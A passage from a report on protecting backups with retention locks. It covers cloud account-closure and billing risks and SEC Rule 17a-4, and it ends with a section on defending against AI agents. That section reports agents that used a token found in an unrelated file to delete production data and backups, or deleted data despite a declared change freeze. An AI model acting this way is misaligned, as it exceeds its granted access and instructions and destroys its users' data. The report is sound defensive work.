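After an account closes, its owner may soon be unable to receive the confirmation email if the root user's address is on a domain registered in that account through Route 53, AWS's domain registration service. AWS sends warnings for up to five days after the closure and then suspends the domain, which stops email to that address. According to AWS, the owner then can't receive the email needed to recover the account, which is itself needed to reinstate the domain. Route 53 permanently deletes the domain after 30 days. The owner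 can avoid this by registering the domain in a different account or using a root address on another domain.

According to AWS, the owner of a closed account can reopen it by signing in as its root user and submitting a request. For a member account, the request has to come from the management account, so a company whose accounts are all closed would need to reopen the management account first. Services can take up to 24 hours to restart. AWS advises customers who use a multi-factor login device to keep it until the post-closure period is over, because they may still need it to sign in.

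The owner also has to pay any outstanding balance in full within 30 days of the closure. If someone closes an account on 15 January, AWS sends the final bill in early February, and the 30 days end on 14 February. An owner who discovers the closure in March still has several weeks of the post-closure period left, but may have missed the payment deadline. Keeping a working payment card on the account reduces this risk.

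### When a customer stops paying AWS

An unpaid bill can have the same result even if nobody asks to close the account. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, AWS may suspend a customer for breaching its payment obligations as soon as AWS gives notice. According to an answer by David C in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, the customer then can't reach its stored data, but AWS doesn't delete the data immediately and keeps charging for storage.

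AWS gives different figures for how long a customer has before an account's closure becomes permanent. According to its article on reactivating a suspended account, AWS closes the account 30 days after suspension and makes the closure permanent 60 days later. In its account guide and its article on reopening accounts, AWS allows 90 days from closure. The figures may describe different cases, since 30 days of suspension and 60 of closure also add up to 90. AWS doesn't explain the difference, so a customer should plan for the earlier date.

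The table applies both counts to an account that AWS suspends on 1 March.

| Event | If closure becomes permanent after 60 days | If closure becomes permanent after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| AWS suspends the account | 1 March | 1 March |
| AWS closes the account | 31 March | 31 March |
| Last day to pay the balance | 30 April | 30 April |
| Closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the data | 30 May | 29 June |

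The table's payment deadline is 30 days after closure, as AWS states in all three of those places. In an older article about errors in closing accounts, AWS gives 60 days. Here too, the shorter figure is safer to plan for. On that basis, the customer has 60 days from suspension to pay, even though AWS keeps the data for at least another month.

AWS promises less in the contract than in these guides. If a customer closes its own account, AWS agrees not to remove the customer's content for 30 days after the contract ends. This promise doesn't apply if AWS ends the contract for cause, which it can do when a bill is still unpaid 30 days after suspension. The longer periods in the guides are AWS's published practice, and a customer who has stopped paying has no contractual right to them.

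Paying on time doesn't guarantee that the account will last as long as the lock. AWS can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and would then leave the content in place for another 30 days. A customer with a ten-year lock could therefore have as little as 60 days to copy everything elsewhere. AWS can also suspend an account that poses a security risk or whose use could be fraudulent, so an intruder who misuses an account might cause its suspension. Bankruptcy is another ground for suspension, so a failed company's records may be at risk when its creditors and investigators need them.

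Compensation would be small. AWS excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and generally limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For 100 TB in S3 Standard, at the $2,304 a month calculated earlier, the limit would be $27,648.

### Google Cloud's lien and what it leaves open

When someone locks a bucket's retention policy, Google Cloud automatically places a lien on the project that contains the bucket, which blocks deletion of the project. Cohasset Associates' advice to place a lien by hand is still useful for projects that rely on Object Retention Lock, because Google ties the automatic lien to locking a bucket's policy.

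The lien adds a step but doesn't require a second person. Anyone with the project's Owner role or the narrower Lien Modifier role can remove it, and an intruder with the Owner role could then shut down the project. With the lien in place, a careless cleanup script would fail to delete the project. To stop an intruder as well, the company has to keep both roles away from the identities that people and programs use every day.

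Google allows 30 days to restore a project after someone shuts it down. However, Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* warns that Cloud Storage deletes its resources much sooner and that they may not be fully recoverable even if the owner restores the project in time. Google gives no number of days for storage and states no exemption for locked buckets, so it is safest to assume that a locked bucket could disappear soon after the shutdown.

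In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a user named Arine describes a case that fits this warning. Arine deleted a project that seemed to be out of use, then found two weeks later that a website still relied on its pictures. Arine restored the project within the 30 days and recovered some resources, but not the storage bucket. The post doesn't mention a retention lock, so it is evidence about ordinary buckets only.

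Locked data could also be lost through billing, which the lien doesn't cover. A billing administrator can disable billing on a project without being one of its owners. Google Cloud then shuts down all the project's paid services and may remove some resources permanently. If the billing account itself closes, for example because of an unpaid balance, the same happens to every project that uses it. Google Cloud says only that it may remove resources if a billing account stays invalid for a "protracted period". It documents no exception for locked buckets here either.

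Google can also suspend a project for breaking its terms of service. It emails the owners, who can appeal, but it marks the project for deletion if the suspension lasts more than nine months. That is plenty of time if someone reads the email, but it may not be enough for a ten-year archive whose only named owner has left.

If a project loses its last owner, Google treats it as orphaned and immediately marks it for deletion, unless it meets one of several conditions, such as having a billing account or belonging to an organisation. According to Google Cloud, deleting a personal Google account also deletes any project outside an organisation that the account alone owns. A company can avoid both problems by putting the project in an organisation, which Google recommends for all production projects. Google also advises having more than one owner.

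### Azure and Wasabi

Azure lets customers delete a container with a locked policy only if the container is empty, and the same rule applies to storage accounts with version-level protection turned on. Since nobody can empty a locked container before the retention period ends, an administrator can't get around the lock by deleting the container or account that holds the data. This is stronger protection than Google's lien, which an owner can remove, or AWS's 90-day delay, which starts as soon as someone closes the account.

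The rule covers a customer's deletion requests but not unpaid bills, which fall under the contract's ordinary retention terms. Microsoft doesn't specify the length of that retention period in its overview of immutable storage. A company that keeps locked records on Azure should find the figure in its own agreement and include it in its recovery plan, since a five-year retention policy doesn't extend that period.

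*Pay-Go Delinquency Timing* describes what happens when monthly customers of Wasabi, a smaller storage provider, miss a payment. They keep full access for the first 30 days. Wasabi blocks uploads from day 31 and all access from day 61, and it deletes the account after day 90. The timetable includes no exception for locked data. *Pay-Go*, Wasabi's shorter guide to the same process, gives no fixed day for deletion.

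Wasabi's block on uploads causes backup jobs to start failing a month before the owner loses access to the existing copies and two months before Wasabi deletes them. These failures are a useful warning only if somebody investigates them.

| Provider | Can the customer's own administrators remove what surrounds the lock? | What happens if the customer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, by closing the account; deletion follows after 90 days | Closure 30 days after suspension; deletion 60 or 90 days after that |
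| Google Cloud | Yes, after removing the lien; storage may go well before 30 days | Paid services stop; Google may remove resources after an unspecified period |
| Azure | No, while locked containers hold data | The contract's general retention terms apply |
| Wasabi | Not covered in its payment timetable | No uploads from day 31, no access from day 61, deletion after day 90 |

### Blocking closure on AWS

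AWS customers can forbid account closure with a service control policy, which limits what anyone in a member account may do. Since 10 July 2026, AWS has added one to every new organisation created on its website. The policy stops anyone in a member account from closing it or taking it out of the organisation. It doesn't apply to older organisations or those created through the API, so most existing customers have to add it themselves.

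Forbidding accounts to leave an organisation matters as much as forbidding their closure. AWS's *CIRT insights*, by the company's incident response team, describes intruders who take over a member account and then remove it from its organisation. The organisation's policies, including any against closing the account, then stop applying to it, and the organisation's central logs and billing alerts no longer cover it. The team recommends that every customer check whether a policy forbids leaving, and calls this the control with the highest impact for the least effort.

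AWS also lets companies remove root credentials from their member accounts and recommends doing so. An intruder then has no root password to steal in the account that holds the backups.

None of these measures stops someone in the management account, because service control policies don't apply there. AWS suggests a different kind of policy for that account, which denies its users and programs permission to close member accounts that the company has listed or tagged, for example as "Critical". This prevents accidental closures and restrains users and programs with limited rights, but an administrator who can edit the policies or tags can undo it. The company should therefore have as few such administrators as possible and run no ordinary workloads in the management account.

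AWS has also begun to offer a limited number of customers a new settings website, where they can close the management account and what AWS calls projects. Companies with access should test whether their existing policies block closure there too.

A more reliable defence is to keep one copy of the backups beyond the management account's reach. A standalone account would do this, since only its own root user can close it, but the company couldn't protect it with a service control policy. A second, very small organisation avoids that problem. The backups sit in a member account, which a service control policy prevents from closing itself or leaving, and the new organisation's management account is used only to set that policy and pay the bill. Different people should hold the credentials for the two organisations, or an intruder who compromises one administrator could still close both.

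### Bills, contacts and a copy elsewhere

The second copy also needs its own payment method. A company that pays for its working systems and all its backups with one card can lose access to everything when that card expires. AWS may charge any other valid payment method on the account if the main one fails, so adding a second card is a simple precaution. On Google Cloud, the backup project should have its own billing account with a different administrator, so that a mistake or a dispute over the main account doesn't shut down the backups.

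With separate billing, nobody may notice a small bill for an account that people rarely open. At least two people should receive the billing emails, at an address that doesn't depend on that account, and the company should update the list when either of them leaves. The company should also monitor the bill itself, because in the attack Keinan describes, an intruder stores huge files under a long lock, and the victim would have to pay for them or risk losing the account along with the genuine backups.

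Alerts can cover most of the other routes. AWS's CloudTrail records a `CloseAccountResult` event when a member account closes, and other events when an account leaves its organization or the management account removes it. A later event, `AccountDepartedOrganization`, appears only after the 90 days are over, when it's too late to act. AWS (2025) also added a State field to its list of accounts to distinguish accounts that a customer has closed from those that AWS has suspended. The older Status field shows "SUSPENDED" in both cases, and AWS planned to withdraw it from its APIs in September 2026, so monitoring programs that still read it need updating. On Google Cloud, the equivalent warnings are the removal of a lien and any change to a project's billing.

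An intruder who controls the management account may be able to switch off alerts that run inside it. A check run from an unrelated account is harder to suppress. Once a day, a program there can try to read a small file stored beside the backups and alert someone if the read fails. This would detect a closure, a suspension or disabled billing within a day, leaving nearly all of AWS's 90 days to respond. On Google Cloud, a day may be a large part of the time available.

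Even a well-protected second account with the same provider depends on that provider's decisions. AWS, for example, could suspend all of a company's accounts for suspected fraud, or end its contract for all of them. Only a copy with another provider, or on the company's own hardware, protects against this. Like any second copy, it needs its own lock and credentials. The company also has to pay for it separately and find out how long the second provider keeps data after a missed payment.

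## What SEC Rule 17a-4 and similar rules require

Storage vendors often cite Rule 17a-4, a record-keeping rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as evidence that their retention locks are strong. The rule is meant to ensure that the SEC can inspect stockbrokers' records years after a trade. Until 2023, brokers who kept those records electronically had to use WORM storage. They can now comply without a lock, so a buyer can infer less than before from a claim that a product meets the rule.

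### Which records brokers have to keep

Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. A parallel rule, 18a-6, covers firms that aren't broker-dealers but deal in security-based swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on securities such as shares or bonds.

How long a broker must keep a record depends on its type. The table gives some of the minimum periods in force in July 2026, according to *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

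| Record | Minimum retention period |
|---|---|
| Blotters (daily records of trades and cash movements) | Six years |
| Business communications, bank statements and written agreements | Three years |
| Records of the terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that review unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months |
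| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm and any successor |

A firm that leaves the business must still keep its records until these periods end. Hiring an outside storage company doesn't relieve a firm of this duty either.

Several of the retention periods start with an event that nobody can date in advance. AWS's event holds address this problem. A broker could put a customer's account-opening papers under an event hold with a six-year duration and release the hold when the account closes. Minute books have no end date, so they need a hold that stays in place as long as the firm exists.

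Brokers must also keep, for three years, written documentation of any unauthorised access to customer information that they detect, including how they responded and recovered. Investigators' findings after an attack therefore become records too, and the firm shouldn't keep its only copy on the system the intruder reached.

### From optical discs to software

SEC staff first let brokers use optical discs in a June 1993 letter that set conditions. According to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, these included a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format and a duplicate of every disc at another site.

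The SEC had meanwhile proposed a formal rule that described a laser burning a pattern into a metallic film. In the 13 letters the SEC received, several commenters pointed out that this covered only one way of writing a disc, and some asked the SEC to allow other media, such as optical tape. In the final rule, the SEC (1997) set standards for the storage without naming a technology.

The SEC also considered whether to let brokers keep handwritten records this way, because a forgery is harder to spot in an image than on paper. It allowed this after generally good experience with microfilm, which has the same weakness. WORM storage can show only that nobody has changed the image of an order ticket since the firm stored it, not that the ticket was genuine.

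By 2003, vendors were selling systems that stored a retention period with each record on ordinary magnetic disks and blocked any change until the period ended. Brokers asked whether these systems counted as non-erasable. The SEC agreed in *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) that they did, provided that built-in hardware and software codes prevented anyone from altering or erasing a record during its required retention period. Records did not need this protection after that period.

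The SEC distinguished these systems from ones that "only mitigate the risk" of deletion. It said that passwords, authentication and approval policies are insufficient because someone can still delete the record. A digital fingerprint is also not enough, because it can be used to detect that a record has changed but doesn't preserve the original.

This test helps sort the lock modes that cloud providers now offer. S3's compliance mode fits the description closely. Governance mode looks inadequate on its own because its protection depends on who has the bypass permission, which is an access control. A compliance-mode Vault Lock has the same problem during its grace time.

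The 2003 guidance also covered mistakes in setting up a lock. The SEC wanted senior managers to approve the configuration, and thought it prudent to retain permanently any record that arrived without a retention date. S3 leaves such an object unlocked. Permanent retention by default protects records better but makes mistakes more expensive.

Brokers must also be able to keep records beyond the normal retention period when another legal duty requires it, for example after a subpoena. A legal hold extends retention, as long as someone applies it before the lock ends.

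In 2019, the SEC clarified that software alone could meet the WORM requirement. Both interpretations still apply to firms that choose WORM.

### What electronic systems must do

Paragraph (f) of the rule sets conditions for electronic storage, some of which apply to the system itself. The system must either preserve records exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format or keep an audit trail. It must also check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, and include a backup or other redundancy.

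The system must also be able to produce copies of records in both a form that a person can read and a reasonably usable electronic format, meaning one that common software can open. A commenter argued that either should be enough. The SEC (2022) disagreed because a printout of a very large spreadsheet is hard to search, while an examiner visiting an office may just want to read one document.

These requirements make readability part of compliance, so a broker that deletes its archive's encryption key breaks the rule even if every lock holds.

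The firm must also be ready to provide any record immediately and must keep the information needed to find it. If it uses WORM, it needs an audit system that tracks who entered records and what changes they made. The SEC kept this requirement because a WORM system may not generate that history itself.

### The audit-trail alternative

Brokers had complained for years that WORM storage was expensive and served no purpose except compliance. They ran their businesses on databases that changed with every trade, then copied records into a separate WORM archive that was hard to search. Examiners usually asked for data from the working systems rather than the archive. According to the SEC (2022), its staff asked for the WORM copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

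In October 2022, the SEC therefore adopted an audit-trail alternative to WORM that lets brokers keep records on the systems they already use. Brokers had to comply with the amended rule by 3 May 2023, according to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). A broker can use WORM for some records and an audit trail for others. The SEC suggested that WORM might still suit emails.

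For the whole retention period, the system must maintain a complete, time-stamped audit trail that includes:

- all modifications to the record and deletions of any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who took the action, if applicable
- any other information needed to keep the record authentic and reliable and to re-create the original after a change or deletion.

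Suppose a broker's system holds a record of an order for 500 shares. An employee changes the figure to 50 on 3 March, and a colleague deletes the record on 10 March. A WORM system would have prevented both actions. The audit-trail option allows both, but the trail must show who did what and when, and the broker must still be able to produce the original record showing 500 shares.

The alternative allows deletion because the SEC cares whether it can obtain the original record, and it still can if the firm can fully reverse the deletion. The firm therefore has to keep the deleted information, perhaps as an earlier version of the record or in a log detailed enough to rebuild it.

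The audit trail covers only final records. A blotter may change all day as trades arrive, but the rule requires a daily record, so the broker doesn't have to preserve each intermediate state. The SEC removed a phrase about "interim iterations" from its proposal to make this clear.

The SEC also changed the wording about identity after a commenter pointed out that automated processes often act on records. The audit trail must record the time of both human and automated actions, but it must identify an individual only where there is one. The rule doesn't expressly require the program's name. A firm that lets software edit its records should log which program acted and whose credentials it used, because a timestamp alone may not explain why a record disappeared.

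The SEC said it designed the audit trail to protect records as well as WORM storage does. That is plausible when a firm is being investigated and its trail is intact, but much less so when its storage is attacked. The rule doesn't separately require the trail itself to be in a non-erasable format, so an intruder who can delete the record, its earlier versions and the trail can destroy the original, even though the firm is then in breach. Storing the trail and the original versions under a compliance-mode lock would close this gap, but it would bring back some of the WORM storage that the firm hoped to avoid.

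### Backup copies and shared failures

To protect against losing the only copy, the 1997 version of the rule required brokers to store a duplicate separately from the original. Brokers must now have either a backup record-keeping system or another form of redundancy designed to ensure access to the records. A backup system must meet the other requirements of paragraph (f) and be able to take over if the original system becomes temporarily or permanently inaccessible.

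The SEC added the second option after Microsoft and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body, said that a separate backup system was only one way to achieve redundancy. The SEC expects this option to provide at least as much access as a backup system would. Its examples range from a second set of optical discs to a second group of servers, and it accepts that disk arrays can also provide redundancy.

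Commenters also asked about distance between the copies. The SEC said enough geographic separation might be part of achieving redundancy, but it didn't set a minimum. It gave a natural disaster and a power cut as examples of what could go wrong.

These are mostly accidents, and a design that handles them well can fail completely against an intruder. Keeping copies in two distant regions protects the records from a flood in one region, but not from the permanent closure of a cloud account that holds both copies. The rule doesn't require separate accounts, administrators, payment methods or encryption keys for the two copies, so a broker has to add those protections itself.

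### Who promises to hand over the records

The SEC also wants access to a broker's records if the broker can't or won't provide them. Since 1997, brokers using electronic storage have needed an outside party that can download their records and has promised in writing to do so for regulators. Critics said that giving an outsider access to confidential systems exposed firms to data leaks.

The SEC first proposed to replace the outside party with a senior officer of the firm. Some commenters objected that an independent party gives brokers a reason to cooperate, since regulators can get the records without the brokers' help. SIFMA also objected, saying it was unrealistic to expect a senior person in a large firm to have every password. Under the final rule, either an unaffiliated third party or a designated executive can sign the undertaking. The executive can appoint up to two officers as substitutes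 and up to three specialists to help.

People in these roles need only to view and download records, so read-only access is safer than access that also lets them delete records or change their locks. An account that can reach every record in the firm is already a valuable target, and those extra permissions could let an attacker destroy the records too.

Companies that store the records, including cloud providers, must give a separate undertaking. In the traditional version, the company promises to let the SEC examine the records and to supply copies. Cloud providers said they couldn't promise this because their customers control the systems. Since the 2022 amendments, a provider can instead promise to help with access as far as it is able and not to obstruct it, but only if the broker can reach its records without the provider's help, including help decrypting them.

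The provider makes the same promise to a trustee who takes over a failed broker. This partly addresses the risk that a bankrupt customer's cloud account might close before investigators can copy its contents. But the promise covers only access, download and transfer. It doesn't commit the provider to store the records for any particular time or without payment, so a trustee would still need to deal with the bill quickly.

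The newer wording hasn't satisfied the industry. In October 2025, SIFMA (2025) asked the SEC to drop the storage companies' undertakings altogether and said some cloud providers refuse to give them. A broker should therefore get the signed undertaking before locking years of records with a provider, since it can't delete them early if the provider then refuses.

### Looser standards in related rules

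Other American rules leave more to the firm's judgement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, revised its electronic record-keeping rule, Rule 1.31, in 2017. The revised rule requires "appropriate systems and controls" that ensure records are authentic and reliable. Later that year, five trade associations petitioned the SEC to adopt a similar standard.

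They argued that a general principle leaves room for new technology, while even an audit-trail requirement commits firms to particular features. The SEC replied that the general duty to preserve records already implies suitable controls, so the CFTC's wording might add nothing. It preferred to require a result that an examiner could test, for example by asking a broker to produce the original of an altered record.

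The SEC's argument is stronger for anyone assessing a backup product. If a vendor claims that nobody can delete a locked file, a buyer can test that by trying to delete one. The phrase "appropriate controls" could describe a retention lock, but it could also describe a good password policy, which the SEC rejected as a substitute for WORM in 2003.

The SEC exempts swap dealers that answer to a banking regulator from both its WORM and audit-trail requirements, to avoid conflicts with the banking rules. Other dealers under Rule 18a-6 had to meet neither requirement before the 2022 amendments, and must now meet one or the other.

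According to SIFMA, investment advisers must keep communications for five years and brokers for three. A firm registered as both has to work out which rules cover a message and lock it until the last applicable retention period ends.

### What a Cohasset assessment covers

Cloud providers support their claims about Rule 17a-4 with reports from Cohasset Associates, the consultancy that assessed Google's locks and Amazon's archive service. The old rule gave vendors a reason to obtain such reports. A broker had to notify its examining authority before using electronic storage, and had to do so 90 days in advance if the storage wasn't an optical disc. The broker, the vendor or another party with suitable expertise also had to state that the storage met the rule's conditions.

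The 2022 amendments abolished both the notice and the statement. A broker may now choose to rely on a favourable report as evidence, but it isn't SEC approval, and the broker remains responsible if the records disappear.

Google commissioned the assessment of its own storage and has an interest in a favourable result. The technical findings may still be right, and the report is detailed enough for readers to compare them with Google's documentation, but a buyer should also check them against its own test.

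Cohasset's *Compliance Assessment Report* (2024), on a Broadcom product, explains that Cohasset assesses systems against the technical requirements in paragraph (f)(2) of Rule 17a-4 and its equivalent in Rule 18a-6. Paragraph (f)(3) contains the firm's duties, and paragraph (i) contains the storage companies' undertakings. A product can therefore pass the assessment while a broker that uses it breaks the rule, for example because nobody has signed the undertaking.

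The customer also has to use the configuration that Cohasset assessed. A favourable finding about Google's locked mode doesn't apply to a broker that leaves its retention policy unlocked. An assessment also can't establish that the broker chose the right retention period for each record or that every record reached the bucket.

The customer also has to prevent account closure, so Cohasset advises placing a lien on a Google project. An assessment of the lock, however thorough, can't guarantee that the broker's administrators will keep a customer-managed key.

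Vendors seek these assessments for backup products as well as archives. Cohasset, for example, has assessed Oracle's Recovery Appliance, which backs up databases. A buyer of such a product should read the conditions attached to the finding of compliance as well as the finding itself, because each condition may describe a way around the retention controls that the software still allows.

### Penalties and the search for a narrower rule

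The SEC can punish firms that fail to keep records, even if nobody shows that the missing records concealed other misconduct. It issued its 2003 guidance after brokers had deleted emails, and said the deletions confirmed the need to protect records. The largest recent enforcement campaign concerned "off-channel" communications, business messages that staff sent through apps or personal accounts their employers didn't archive.

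Estimates of the penalties vary widely. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) puts the total imposed by the SEC and FINRA since 2022 at more than $1.1 billion. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* reports SIFMA's figure of more than $2.2 billion for the SEC's cases. Neither explains the difference. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off Channel Communications Rules* describes a single round of settlements in which a group of firms admitted the facts and agreed to pay a combined $63.1 million.

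A stronger retention lock would not have prevented these breaches, because a message that never reaches the archive gets no retain-until date. To prevent them, a firm has to capture business messages from every channel it allows staff to use, and stop staff from doing business on any other.

AltsWire reports that enforcement of this kind has slowed since the SEC's leadership changed. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has criticised the earlier approach, and the agency now plans to narrow the rule. Brokers must keep communications that relate to their "business as such", a phrase that Sidley says has been in the rule, undefined, since 1961. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test.

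SIFMA also wants a uniform three-year period for brokers and advisers. Sidley's account of the SEC's plans focuses on which messages firms must keep and doesn't mention changing the choice between WORM and an audit trail.

Narrowing the rule wouldn't shorten existing locks. If a broker has put messages under a three-year compliance-mode lock and the SEC later decides that firms needn't keep them, the broker still can't delete them until the lock ends. This is a reason to lock records only for the required period and extend the lock when necessary.

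### Why "compliant" doesn't mean "undeletable"

There is a good argument for using the WORM standard to choose backup storage. The SEC designed it for data whose owner may want to destroy it. The owner has administrators, passwords and the right to change policies, so the SEC refused to count controls that depend on them. A thief who takes over an administrator's account has much the same powers, so a lock that can resist a dishonest broker's own staff should also resist the thief, at least when the attack consists of requests to delete locked data.

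A product can now support compliance with Rule 17a-4 and still let users delete records, because the rule's audit-trail option allows deletion if the firm can re-create the records. A vendor's claim to support compliance therefore doesn't establish that records can't be deleted. Buyers need to ask whether the claim refers to the audit-trail option or the write-once option.

Some of the protection that people credit to WORM storage comes from the law. The storage software might not stop a broker from closing its cloud account or deleting its encryption key, but the broker would still owe the SEC the records and could face a large fine. That threat deters a firm with a licence, assets and named executives. It doesn't deter an anonymous intruder, or a program, which can't pay a fine or lose a licence. If either destroys the records, the SEC may penalise the broker.

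Compliance archives also serve a different purpose from backups. The trade associations that petitioned the SEC described WORM data as a static snapshot of a record, and contrasted it with a complete system that a firm could use to resume work after a disaster. An archive might hold every email and trade confirmation for six years but none of the software, settings or databases the firm needs to resume business. The firm needs separate backups for those, and Rule 17a-4 doesn't require it to lock backups that contain no required records.

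A company using the standard for backups should add a technical control wherever the rule relies on the firm's good behaviour. For example, the rule holds a broker responsible if it closes an account, but a backup needs a policy that blocks the closure.

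## Protecting a backup from an AI agent with broad privileges

Many companies now give AI agents credentials to create and delete servers, databases and backups. A person sets the agent's goal, and an AI model chooses each step towards it, often running commands without asking first.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that sells software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

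The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this, it searched for an API token, a code that lets a program send requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

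The token also allowed its holder to delete storage. In nine seconds, with a single request and no confirmation step, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

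The incident happened on 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Crane's post confirms this by describing 23 April as the day before the incident. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the post to Saturday 25 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April.

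Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway published its own account the next day. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" even if a customer hasn't set up backups. The agent's request had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

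Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, but the API request the agent used skipped the delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and now also delays the deletion of the backups.

Crane wrote that Railway gave every token full power over an account. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Even a project token does more to restrict where a program can act than what it can do there, and Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

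### What a lock would have saved

A retention lock could have protected a backup of PocketOS's database, but not the live database, because bookings change all day and locked data can't be changed. If PocketOS had exported the database every night to a compliance-mode bucket in an account that the token couldn't reach, Crane could have restored it without waiting for Railway and would have lost about a day of bookings at most.

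Governance mode might not have protected the backup. The token had the widest access that Railway offers, and the nearest AWS equivalent is an administrator's key, which often includes the permission to bypass governance mode. S3 also requires an extra header on the request. That may stop a careless script, but an agent can read the error, look up the documentation and resend the request with the header. The PocketOS agent had already responded to one obstacle by finding another credential.

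A 48-hour delay would have been enough here, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and would have had nearly two days left to cancel the deletion. A copy that the customer's token couldn't destroy eventually saved the data. But PocketOS hadn't arranged that copy, and for more than a day nobody could tell Crane whether it was usable.

### Other reported deletions

In July 2025, before the PocketOS case, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent ran its commands even though the user, Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes.

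*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, March 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database on AWS while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written plan, and it deleted the database's snapshots as well. According to Tom's Hardware, Grigorev has stopped the agent from running Terraform commands and now reviews each plan and carries out any destructive step himself.

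A fourth story turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent had erased the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director said a backup had failed. The producers could re-edit the series from the surviving raw footage, but the launch slipped into 2027. TV4 hasn't published details of its backup system, but a lock wouldn't have helped if the backup job never produced a usable copy.

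### How an agent differs from a dishonest employee

Security teams have long planned for insiders who misuse their access. An AI agent with the same access differs from a human insider in ways that affect which defences work.

An AI agent works quickly, and no one can respond to an alert in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. An alert therefore helps only if the deletion has a built-in delay. An agent can also send requests to the storage, key-management and account services within the same minute, whereas a person would probably need to look up how each one works.

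An agent may also use any credential it can find, whereas most employees would know not to use a colleague's token they came across in an unrelated file. The PocketOS agent used a token it found this way, so the limits of its official permissions didn't matter. A company therefore has to assume that an agent can use every key on the agent's computer.

Penalties don't deter an AI agent the way they may deter an employee, who could lose a job or go to prison for deleting the backups. Only its instructions restrain it, and these can fail. Crane's project had rules against destructive commands, but the rule that the agent quoted afterwards was about commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so an agent could follow it and still delete a volume. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are advice and that the services it uses have to enforce the limits.

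Abdelwahab adds that agents often misjudge how much damage a command will do, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. This explanation fits the case, although Railway had reason to direct attention to the agent. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent was trying to do harm.

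An agent like this is in one respect easier to stop than a ransomware gang, because it isn't specifically trying to destroy the backups. A small obstacle might have stopped the agent at PocketOS. But an owner can't know in advance which obstacles an agent will work around, and someone who hijacked one would have all of its access and a reason to destroy the backups. It is therefore safer to choose protections that would withstand a ransomware gang.

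Crane suggests that services should ask for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and gives the example of typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that. Crane's other suggestion, approval by text message or email, is better, provided the agent can't read the messages.

### A test of reach and delay

An owner can check whether a backup is safe from an agent by working out what the agent could reach. The owner lists every credential the agent holds, then adds any that those could lead to, such as keys in files the agent can read, passwords in stores it can open, roles it can switch to and permissions it could grant itself by editing a policy. Each addition may lead to others, so the owner keeps checking until there are no more to add.

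Next, the owner lists every escape hatch that any of these credentials can open. The backup passes if none of them works immediately and each delayed one takes longer than the owner needs to notice it and stop it. If *w* is the delay before the data is lost, *n* the time until somebody notices and *s* the time to stop it, every reachable route must satisfy

*w* > *n* + *s*

An immediate route has a delay of zero, so it always fails.

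*n* and *s* have to be realistic for a bad week. An alert that arrives on Friday evening may go unanswered until Tuesday if Monday is a holiday. An alert doesn't count if the agent can switch it off, and a response doesn't count if it needs a login that the agent can revoke.

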